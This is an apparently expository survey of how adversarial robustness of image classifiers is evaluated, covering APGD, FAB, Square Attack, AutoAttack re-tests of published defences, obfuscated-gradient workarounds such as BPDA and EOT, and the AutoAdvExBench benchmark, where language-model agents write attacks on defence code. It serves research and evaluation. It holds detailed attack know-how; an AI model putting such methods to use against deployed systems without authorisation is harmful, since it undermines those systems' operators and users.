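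1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

For example, if the loss rose in 16 of the first 22 steps, just under 75%, the step size drops from 16/255 to 8/255. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point it has found. The attack therefore explores the allowed range with large steps first, then refines its best result with small ones. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the last step changes a pixel value by only a sixteenth of a unit on the 0 to 255 scale.

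Croce and Hein also ran APGD on the 43 networks from their comparison of fixed step sizes, with the same number of steps and restarts. APGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the C and W loss and 35 with the DLR loss. The comparison is demanding because a user would have to run all six versions to know which was best. The exceptions are mainly networks that seem to mask their gradients, where very large fixed steps worked better.

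Under APGD, the 43 networks' average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with C and W and 48.53% with DLR. These averages are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.9 points lower than with the fixed-step version that most often did best. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowers the average by 5.5 points, so the choice of loss matters more than the automatic step size.

AutoAttack uses APGD twice. The first attack is a single untargeted run of 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein kept this loss because it is so widely used and because it worked best against defences that contain randomness. The second attack uses a targeted DLR loss, with a separate run of 100 steps for each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes t:

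targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_(1) − ( z_(3) + z_(4) ) / 2 )

The targeted loss has a different denominator because the untargeted denominator, z_(1) − z_(3), can make the gradient zero. If the network is right and the target has the third-highest logit, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal, so the loss would stay at −1 however the image changed.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

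The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), comes from an earlier paper by Croce and Hein, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image, and the user then compares the size of that change with the limit, whereas PGD looks for any such change within a limit set in advance.

FAB treats the network as linear around the current image. Under that assumption, the points at which a wrong class l draws level with the correct class y form a flat boundary, and its l-infinity distance from the current image is

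d = | z_l − z_y | / ‖ ∇ₓz_l − ∇ₓz_y ‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all 3,072 entries of the gradient difference. If the logits are 2 apart and this sum is 100, the estimated distance is 0.02, which is inside the limit of 0.0314. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the distance stays at 0.02. Large logits, which can stop a cross-entropy attack completely, therefore have no effect on FAB.

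In each step, FAB finds two points on this boundary, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original image. It moves to a weighted average of the two and then slightly past it. If it used only the first point, the search would cross the boundary quickly but often much farther from the original than necessary. If the new image fools the network, FAB records the size of the change, goes 10% of the way back towards the original, and continues from there. It finishes with three short search steps between the best adversarial example and the original image. The method has no step size to set.

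Ordinary FAB needs the gradient of every class in every step, which takes too much computation for data sets with hundreds of classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class at a time, with nine runs of 100 steps. Croce and Hein compared the two versions and found the targeted one stronger on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 networks but weaker on eight of nine MNIST networks.

### A search without gradients

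The last attack is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), designed for an attacker who can see the network's class scores but not its weights. It makes a random change to the image, keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and otherwise discards it. Gradient masking cannot interfere with the attack because it never computes or estimates a gradient.

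The search starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel in each stripe by the full epsilon. Each later attempt changes a square at a random position, setting each colour channel across the whole square to either epsilon above or epsilon below its original values. Nearly every pixel value therefore stays at one end of its allowed range, where Andriushchenko and colleagues found that successful changes usually lie. They chose squares because convolutional networks process images in small square patches.

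In AutoAttack, the squares start at about 80% of the image, or 29 by 29 pixels on CIFAR-10. Their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 attempts, ending at 4 by 4 pixels. The attack stops when it succeeds or has used its 5,000 queries, each a single run of the network on one altered image.

### Four attacks and one verdict per image

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. The table shows the accuracy of five networks under each attack and under all four together. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for the first four networks and 0.031 for the last.

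| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Bilateral training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

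On the first network, the other three attacks together succeed on only one image, out of 10,000, where the targeted DLR attack fails. Targeted DLR also finds nearly all the adversarial examples on most networks with ordinary adversarial training. Combining attacks matters more on the second network, where the strongest single attack, FAB, fails on 217 images that the others can attack successfully.

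The last three networks show why Croce and Hein wanted attacks that fail for different reasons. The cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples on the third network, although they exist for every image. FAB misses more than half of the images on the fourth. The fifth network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so its output changes abruptly and its gradient is uninformative. Its accuracy under FAB equals its clean accuracy, so FAB never succeeds, while Square Attack does better than all the gradient attacks.

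Across the whole re-test, the targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. With this attack, measured robust accuracy was never more than 12 percentage points above the lowest value from any single attack on the same network. The largest such gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein collected 49 networks from recent papers on defences. 43 of them were trained against l-infinity changes, and the other six against l2 changes, where the limit is on the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any single pixel value. The networks classify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Croce and Hein ran the attack with the same settings on every network, using the full test sets except for ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

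AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 networks, so the published figures for those 48 were too high. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, 12 of which were trained on CIFAR-10, and more than 30 points for eight of the 13.

The one exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, who train networks so that the loss is nearly linear around each image. They had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of three images. According to Croce and Hein, the reported figure came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. That is 36,000 gradient computations per image, while AutoAttack uses about 1,900, plus 5,000 queries without gradients. A thorough evaluation by a defence's own developers can thus be as good as an outside one.

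Croce and Hein tested nine results for randomised defences separately. Such a network can classify the same image differently from one run to the next, so they averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and repeated the final classification five times. They left out FAB, or found it of little use, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo its result. Accuracy was below the published figure in all nine cases, and more than 10 points below it in seven.

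### What happens to the ranking

Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, so we can check whether re-testing changes the order of the scores or only lowers them. The order would stay the same if every published figure had been too high by the same amount. The table lists the ten networks with the highest reported accuracy, and two others for comparison.

| Place by reported accuracy | Defence | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack | Place by AutoAttack |
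|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | 17 |
| 2 | Bilateral training, network A | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | 22 |
| 3 | Robust self-training | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | 1 |
| 4 | Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | 16 |
| 5 | Bilateral training, network B | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% | 21 |
| 6 | Adversarial training with early stopping | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% | 4 |
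| 7 | Pre-training | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% | 3 |
| 8 | Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% | 19 |
| 9 | Training with unlabelled images | 86.46% | 56.30% | 56.03% | 2 |
| 10 | Replacement for softmax cross-entropy, with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% | 11 |
| 13 | Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% | 5 |
| 17 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 10 |

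Of the five networks with the highest reported accuracy, only Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training network stays in the top five after re-testing. The other four fall below Mądry and colleagues' network, the oldest of the well-known defences, although their reported accuracies were 12 to 22 points higher. Qin and colleagues' network rises from thirteenth to fifth because its original tests were more thorough than those of most other networks.

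Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With n networks, and with d as the difference between a network's two places,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n (n² − 1) )

For these 25 networks, the squared differences add up to 1,604, so

ρ = 1 − 9,624 / 15,600 ≈ 0.38

The 25 networks form 300 pairs. In 96 of these, about a third, the network with the higher reported accuracy has the lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

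Even the correlation of 0.38 depends largely on three networks that had low reported accuracy and score below 1% under AutoAttack. Without them it is 0.10, so the published order of the other 22 was almost unrelated to their order under AutoAttack. Five other networks (adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, sensible adversarial learning and the two with bilateral training) had high reported accuracy and each lost at least 23 points. If those five are left out and the three weak networks are kept, the correlation among the remaining 20 is 0.94. Most published figures were therefore in roughly the right order, and the overall correlation is low because a few at the top were very inflated.

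Subtracting a constant from every reported figure would not help, because the networks would stay in the same order and the rank correlation would remain 0.38. The same is true of any formula that always gives a higher corrected figure for a higher reported one. The corrected figures would also be poor estimates. Subtracting the median reduction for the 25 networks, 4.0 points, would put bilateral network A at 62.9%, which is 36 points too high, and the network trained with unlabelled images at 52.3%, almost 4 points too low. Subtracting the mean, 11.5 points, would put Qin and colleagues' network at 41.3%, about 11.5 points too low, and would still leave bilateral network A 28 points too high.

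The inflated accuracies of the five networks may have been measured correctly. Under APGD with cross-entropy, all five networks are within 4 points of their published accuracies, and four are slightly higher. Accuracy falls sharply only under other attacks, so more steps of the original attack would not have revealed the problem. For instance, the adversarial interpolation network's accuracy is 71.4% under APGD with cross-entropy, 49.4% under APGD with the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts, and 37.5% when the DLR attack tries each wrong class in turn.

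In 2020, high clean accuracy together with high robust accuracy was suspicious. Seven of the 25 networks had clean accuracy above 89.9%, and all seven fell below 37% under AutoAttack. The combination is no longer a useful warning sign, since Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

The reported figures also involve some choice. Croce and Hein list 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, while the original paper gives 45.8%. Using the lower figure would move the network from seventeenth to nineteenth place in the reported order. Testing on subsets adds a sampling error of a point or more to some published figures, but this cannot explain differences of 20 or 30 points.

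### AutoAttack values for the rows of the CAT table

The re-test included some of the defences in the table compiled by Cheng and colleagues. A defence's figure in that table can be replaced with its AutoAttack value only if both were measured on the same trained network. Matching clean accuracies are good evidence that they were.

| Defence | Clean and PGD accuracy in the CAT table | Clean and reported accuracy in the re-test | AutoAttack | Same network? |
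|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 84.36%, 47.18% | 84.36%, 47.18% | 41.44% | yes |
| TRADES | 84.22%, 56.40% | 84.92%, 56.43% | 53.08% (limit 0.031) | probably not |
| Adversarial training | 87.30%, 52.68% | 87.14%, 47.04% | 44.04% | probably not |
| Bilateral training | 91.00%, 57.5% | 92.80%, 58.6% | 29.35% | probably not |
| Bilateral training | 91.00%, 57.5% | 92.82%, 66.9% | 26.93% | probably not |

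Only MMA matches in both figures. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 5.7 points below its reported accuracy, compared with drops of 3.0 and 3.4 points for the networks released by Mądry's and Zhang's groups. MMA's reported figure was therefore more inflated than theirs, so an unusually strong attack is unlikely to explain its last place in the PGD column. The re-test also lists MMA's network as a WRN-28-4, which has about an eighth as many parameters as the WRN-34-10 used for CAT. The CAT table doesn't show this difference.

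The bilateral network in the CAT table is probably not one of the two in the re-test. The reported 66.9% matches Wang and Zhang's best network, which Cheng and colleagues left out. That network's accuracy under AutoAttack is less than half of even the 59.3% that Wang and Zhang measured after 1,000 steps, and the C and W loss left it with 21 points more accuracy than DLR did. The re-test therefore gives good reason to doubt the 57.5% in the compiled table, but it does not provide a figure to replace it.

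The 49 networks did not include dynamic adversarial training, MART, IAAT or CAT, so the re-test did not check the highest figure in the compiled table, CAT's 73% under PGD.

### A re-test on VGG-16

CAT and IAAT do appear in a smaller comparison by Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The researchers trained a VGG-16 with each of five defences rather than downloading networks. They used the same optimiser, batch size and number of epochs for all five, and took each method's own settings from its paper. This removes most of the differences in training that complicate the larger re-test.

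They limit perturbations to 0.024, or 6.1 on the 0 to 255 scale, instead of 8. They chose the smallest value at which an undefended network's accuracy falls below 1%. Their figures can be compared with one another but not with results at 8/255.

Xia and colleagues first ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss and full access to the network. They then repeated the attack with 22 losses, most of them aimed at a specific class, and added adversarial examples transferred from the other four networks, for a total of 110 attacks on each defence. They took the worst case for each image, as AutoAttack does.

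| Defence | Clean | One white-box attack | Strongest of the 110 attacks | Worst case over all 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.8% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 87.5% | 62.2% | 62.1% | 56.4% |
| Bilateral training | 82.2% | 61.7% | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| IAAT | 87.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| CAT | 88.4% | 62.7% | 61.3% | 56.4% |

Accuracy ranges from 61.7% to 63.0% under one white-box attack and from 55.8% to 57.8% in the worst case. For IAAT, no single attack did better than the first one, but different attacks succeeded on different images, so together they lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Most of the reduction comes from the extra losses, since with cross-entropy alone the transferred examples lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

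The five defences are nearly equal in robustness. The two-point spread in worst-case accuracy could reflect real differences, but part of it could be variation between training runs, since the table has only one result for each method. Accuracy on unaltered images differs more. CAT scores 6.6 points higher than adversarial training there, with the same robust accuracy, which is a real advantage even without the large gain in robustness that its developers claimed.

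In the 2022 version of *CAT*, the VGG-16 trained with CAT was 39 points ahead of adversarial training under 100 steps of PGD, but in this comparison it is only 0.4 points ahead. CAT's accuracy is also lower here, at 62.7% against 75.5%, although the smaller limit in this comparison should make it higher. Xia and colleagues trained for 80 epochs, less than half as long as Cheng's group, and gave VGG-16 a different final part, so their version of CAT may lack something that the original had. The original margin may also have depended on details of training that have little to do with the method. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

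The attack may also have been weak. When Xia and colleagues state a step size, they set it to epsilon divided by the number of steps, so a pixel value changes by the full epsilon only if its gradient never changes sign. If they used the same rule in the main experiment, all five worst-case figures are probably still too high.

Xia and colleagues emphasise a more dramatic result, in which the accuracy of every defence falls below 1% under wider threat models. In these, the attacker may also use changes limited by their total or overall size, or shift pixels to new positions. The networks were not trained against such changes. The result matters to anyone who wants to use these defences in practice, but it does not show how the five compare under the l-infinity limit.

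### Curves in place of single points

The re-tests described so far all measure accuracy at one perturbation limit (epsilon). In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) plotted accuracy against epsilon, and also against the number of attack steps or queries, for eight CIFAR-10 networks with public weights.

For the first type, they find the smallest limit at which an attack succeeds on each image. With an attack such as PGD, this takes a binary search that repeats the attack at different limits. The accuracy at any epsilon is the share of images whose smallest limit is larger than epsilon. FAB produces such a curve from a single run because it searches directly for the smallest change that succeeds.

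The curves for adversarial training and TRADES cross. TRADES is more accurate at an epsilon of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues conclude that a comparison at one limit cannot show that one defence is better than another in general. This is right, but the crossing matters little for the usual benchmark. An epsilon of 0.15 is nearly five times 8/255 and far outside the range in which researchers normally assume an image keeps its label. At 8/255, TRADES is ahead under all four white-box attacks.

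The curves can also be used to check how quickly accuracy falls near the usual limit. Under the basic iterative method (BIM), essentially PGD without a random start, TRADES has 56.8% accuracy at 8/255, and the median smallest limit at which the attack succeeds is 0.037, or about 9.4/255. If that median counts images the network already gets wrong as zero, accuracy at 0.037 is about 50%. Accuracy therefore falls by roughly 5 percentage points for each unit on the 0 to 255 scale, the same rate as for Mądry and colleagues' network.

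The second type of curve shows whether accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped. Dong and colleagues also use these curves to call a defence that takes 100 steps to break more resistant than one that takes 10. The difference matters for an attacker with little time or few queries, but both defences have a robust accuracy of zero.

Their results at 8/255 also show how much a ranking can depend on a single attack. The table compares four of the eight networks. ADP is a group of networks trained to make different predictions from one another, and RSE adds random noise inside the network. The attacks NES and NATTACK use only the class scores.

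| Attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | ADP | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.0% | 60.9% | 56.0% | 29.0% |
| BIM | 48.3% | 56.8% | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| NES | 65.5% | 66.7% | 12.1% | 79.7% |
| NATTACK | 48.6% | 55.8% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

ADP ties with adversarial training under FGSM but is 36 points behind it under BIM. RSE has the highest accuracy of the four under NES, probably because its noise spoils the attack's gradient estimates, but it is third under BIM. Testing many networks with one attack is fair only in the sense that every network faces the same test. If the attack fails on one of them for a reason other than robustness, that network's accuracy will be misleadingly high, and adding more networks to the comparison won't correct the error.

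### Limits of testing in bulk

A re-test can include only the defences whose networks or code are available. Croce and Hein report that several researchers did not reply to their request or could not provide either. The missing defences may be better or worse on average than those tested, and nobody can tell which from the results.

Croce and Hein had only the code for three of the 49 networks, so they retrained them. Any difference from the published figures for these three can come from the retraining as well as from the attack. This is unlikely to change the conclusion about the network with Jacobian regularisation, whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 15.5% to 0.26%. It matters more for smaller drops, such as another retrained network's fall from 47.98% to 44.83%.

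The re-test also ranks trained networks, not the methods used to train them. The 25 CIFAR-10 networks range from a ResNet with 20 layers to a WRN-106-8. One defence, which reduces the curvature of the loss, appears twice, with 38.50% on a WRN-28-10 and 33.70% on a ResNet-18. The top three networks all had extra data or pre-training. AutoAttack reliably shows that the network from robust self-training is more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, but not how much of the 15-point difference comes from the 500,000 additional photographs.

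Like any other attack, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and its fixed settings are too weak for some networks. After the main test, Croce and Hein attacked the k-winners-take-all network again with Square Attack alone, doubling the queries to 10,000 and adding ten restarts. The network's accuracy was 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 18.50% under the standard version of AutoAttack.

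## Attacks designed for one defence, and what a fixed test misses

Extra runs of Square Attack lowered the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy from 18.50% to 8.0%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a network that combines k-winners-take-all with adversarial training. They used an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of a particular defence. Their network may not be the one that Croce and Hein attacked, but the result suggests that AutoAttack's fixed settings missed adversarial examples for nearly a fifth of the images.

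### How a defence can hide its gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can leave an attack without a useful gradient. They call these obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking, and show how an attack can get around each.

Some defences include a step with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.69. Most small changes leave the code as it was, so the gradient is zero. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence normally to get its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the step is a function g that cleans the image and returns nearly the same image,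 the simplest substitute is to pretend that g does nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The result is slightly wrong each time, so the attack often needs more steps.

Other defences make random choices, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages it over n draws r₁ to rₙ of the randomness:

∇ₓ E[ f_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

Suppose that the average gradient for one pixel value is 1 and that the defence adds normally distributed noise to it with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is right 58% of the time with a single draw, 74% with an average of 10 draws, and 98% with an average of 100. Restarts are a poor substitute for averaging, because every run follows equally noisy gradients.

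The remaining defences run a network many times, or solve an optimisation problem, before they classify each image. Differentiating through these steps is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradient can become extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can use BPDA again, or search only among images that the process would leave unchanged.

Square Attack needs no gradients, but it does not solve all these problems. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks using class scores do poorly against randomised defences, where a change to the image can seem to help by chance.

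Randomness also makes it unclear when an attack has succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised defence misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one error. Athalye and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the network is wrong ten times out of ten. Results for two randomised defences are comparable only if the same rule applies to both.

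### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All were said to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031, thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50% alone and 80% with adversarial training. BPDA lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. It also lowered the accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby, from 46% to 9%. The accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, fell to 0% when the attack averaged ten gradients per step. Its developers had tested it only against an attack that takes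 a single gradient step.

Ordinary adversarial training was one of the two defences whose claims held up, with 47% accuracy under attack. Adding thermometer encoding to it made the network less robust. The network probably never learned to resist strong adversarial examples, because the attack its developers trained it with could not find them.

The published results for thermometer encoding already suggested that the direct attack was too weak. It left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on another network lowered it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues list three other warning signs: accuracy that stays high at very large perturbation limits, a one-step attack that does better than a many-step one, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

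### What a checklist can and cannot do

In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* collected such tests in a checklist for researchers who propose a defence. It calls the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A completely ineffective defence could meet all of them, while the paper by Mądry and colleagues, which introduced one of the strongest defences, does not meet every item. Croce and Hein also observed that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still overestimate robustness.

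*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes a completed checklist. Under "adaptive attacks", it lists two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and one designed for its own network. Under "state a precise threat model", it says that the defence has no detector, no denoiser and no masked gradients, but doesn't specify what the attacker may change. This doesn't mean that the defence is weak, but the checklist can't establish whether the tailored attack was a good one, so readers still have to judge that themselves.

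### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. All thirteen were substantially less robust than claimed. The table gives those with clear before-and-after figures on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

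| Defence | Earlier accuracy | Tailored attack | What the earlier attack lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | gradients averaged over nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | numerically stable gradients |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | gradients averaged at every step |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | gradients averaged over the randomness |
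| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | gradients averaged over the randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | a loss that tracks success |

The last defence can reject suspicious images, and its figures apply when it wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones.

The defence with error-correcting codes combines several networks. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture grey. They took the fall in accuracy at larger limits as evidence against gradient masking. But their implementation applied a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient unstable. Removing the redundant steps and using the Carlini-Wagner loss brought accuracy below 20%. Running the attack five times targeting each of the nine wrong classes then brought it below 5%.

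Mixup inference blends the image with other randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its developers ran several attacks to completion and averaged the resulting images, but an average of failed attacks is likely to fail too. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient at every step. Accuracy under this attack was 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scores without Mixup inference, so nearly all the claimed gain disappeared.

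In asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has its own detector, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The developers' attack maximised a loss equal to the highest score among the wrong classes. If every detector's score rises by the same amount, this loss goes up but the prediction doesn't change. More steps or restarts would not correct that. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others.

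ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Combined with adversarial training, it has 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%. Adding ME-Net therefore made adversarial training less effective, as adding thermometer encoding did.

A tailored attack is not always necessary. ADP, the group of networks trained to disagree with one another, fell from 48% to 26% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.01 when Tramèr and colleagues tripled the attack's step size. Using 250 steps lowered its accuracy to 10%, and repeated runs and a different standard attack lowered it to 0%. For the defence that replaces the softmax cross-entropy, the tailored attack reduced accuracy to under 0.5%, but AutoAttack had already reduced it to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defences, and conclude that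 the problem is how researchers apply known tools.

### Purification and other defences that act at prediction time

Purification with diffusion models is harder to test because it combines randomness with a long computation at prediction time. The defence adds random noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations of such defences. One concluded that earlier tests had overestimated the gain in robustness, and the other reported robust accuracy of 45.83%.

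Recent papers still differ widely in the strength of the attacks they use. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) and *Divide and Conquer* (2025) use 200 steps of PGD with EOT on CIFAR-10. *MANI-Pure* (2025) uses 10 steps and averages 10 gradients at each step to keep the computation manageable, for a total of 100 gradient estimates per image. With the same averaging, 200 steps would take 2,000. *NADD* (2026) averages 20 gradients per step.

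Even results in the same table can come from attacks run with different amounts of effort. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), an asterisk marks results from attacks that used half the usual number of iterations to save compute. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a white-box test that takes gradients only through the diffusion model, because another part of the defence clips them. An attack tailored to this defence would try to bypass that part.

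The computation required also limits the number of images. *MANI-Pure* and *Divide and Conquer* both use 512 CIFAR-10 images, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points at 50% accuracy. If two defences are tested on different samples of this size, sampling error can plausibly explain a gap of up to about 6 points between them.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because it takes longer to break, even ten times as long.

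Purification is one of several approaches that do extra computation on each image at prediction time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 evaluation by Croce, Gowal and others that broke nine defences that adapt at test time.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then taking the third-highest score for each class. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They also reported that attacks on the network produced changes people could recognise, such as the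 features of a target class, and presented this as a side-effect of its robustness.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its public code and attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Each attack in rows four to six adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
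| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Adversarial examples made without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Averaged gradients | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% |
| Best of two tailored attacks | 10.9% |

The largest drop came from creating the adversarial examples with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then testing them on the full defence. This is strong evidence that CrossMax had been hiding the gradient.

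Fort found a serious error in their first version and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran in up to 20 stages, and each stage applied the 8/255 limit to the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the figures above come from their corrected version.

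Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. The corrected evaluation gives 13.6% for the public version. The two results are compatible because the networks differ and Fort's figure is an upper bound from his own attack.

He also objects that some successful attacks within 8/255 change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and the audience mostly agreed with the network's "wrong" answers. Two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in about 7% of test images attacked on their best network. A similar share here would explain only a small part of the 51-point fall below AutoAttack's figure. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues also found that some but not all of their perturbations looked like the new class.

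They recommend two checks for future evaluations. The first tests the attack. Researchers retrain the defence's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the attack. It should always succeed, but the attack used in the original evaluation of this defence succeeded only 60% of the time. The second check is a separate program that measures how far the saved adversarial images differ from the originals, which would have caught the error in the limit.

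### Whether AI agents can do the work

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* tests how far AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own, can carry out these attacks. To build it, Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 defences with public code, and got the code for 46 papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified implementations, written to be easy to analyse, from a course on evaluating robustness.

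An agent receives the defence's code, a limit on the changes (8/255 for CIFAR-10) and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries a single-step attack, and extends that attack to many steps.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
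|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The results for Opus 4 and the ensemble come from the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. The count for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code is uncertain because the preprint gives both 6 and 9 out of 51. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

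Much of the gap in results between simplified and real code comes from ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, achieved a single-step attack on 13 and broke 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it had a usable gradient, including 20 at the first stage. No model in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. Other failures were closer to the real difficulty of adaptive attacks. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which was nonzero but gave the attack no useful direction.

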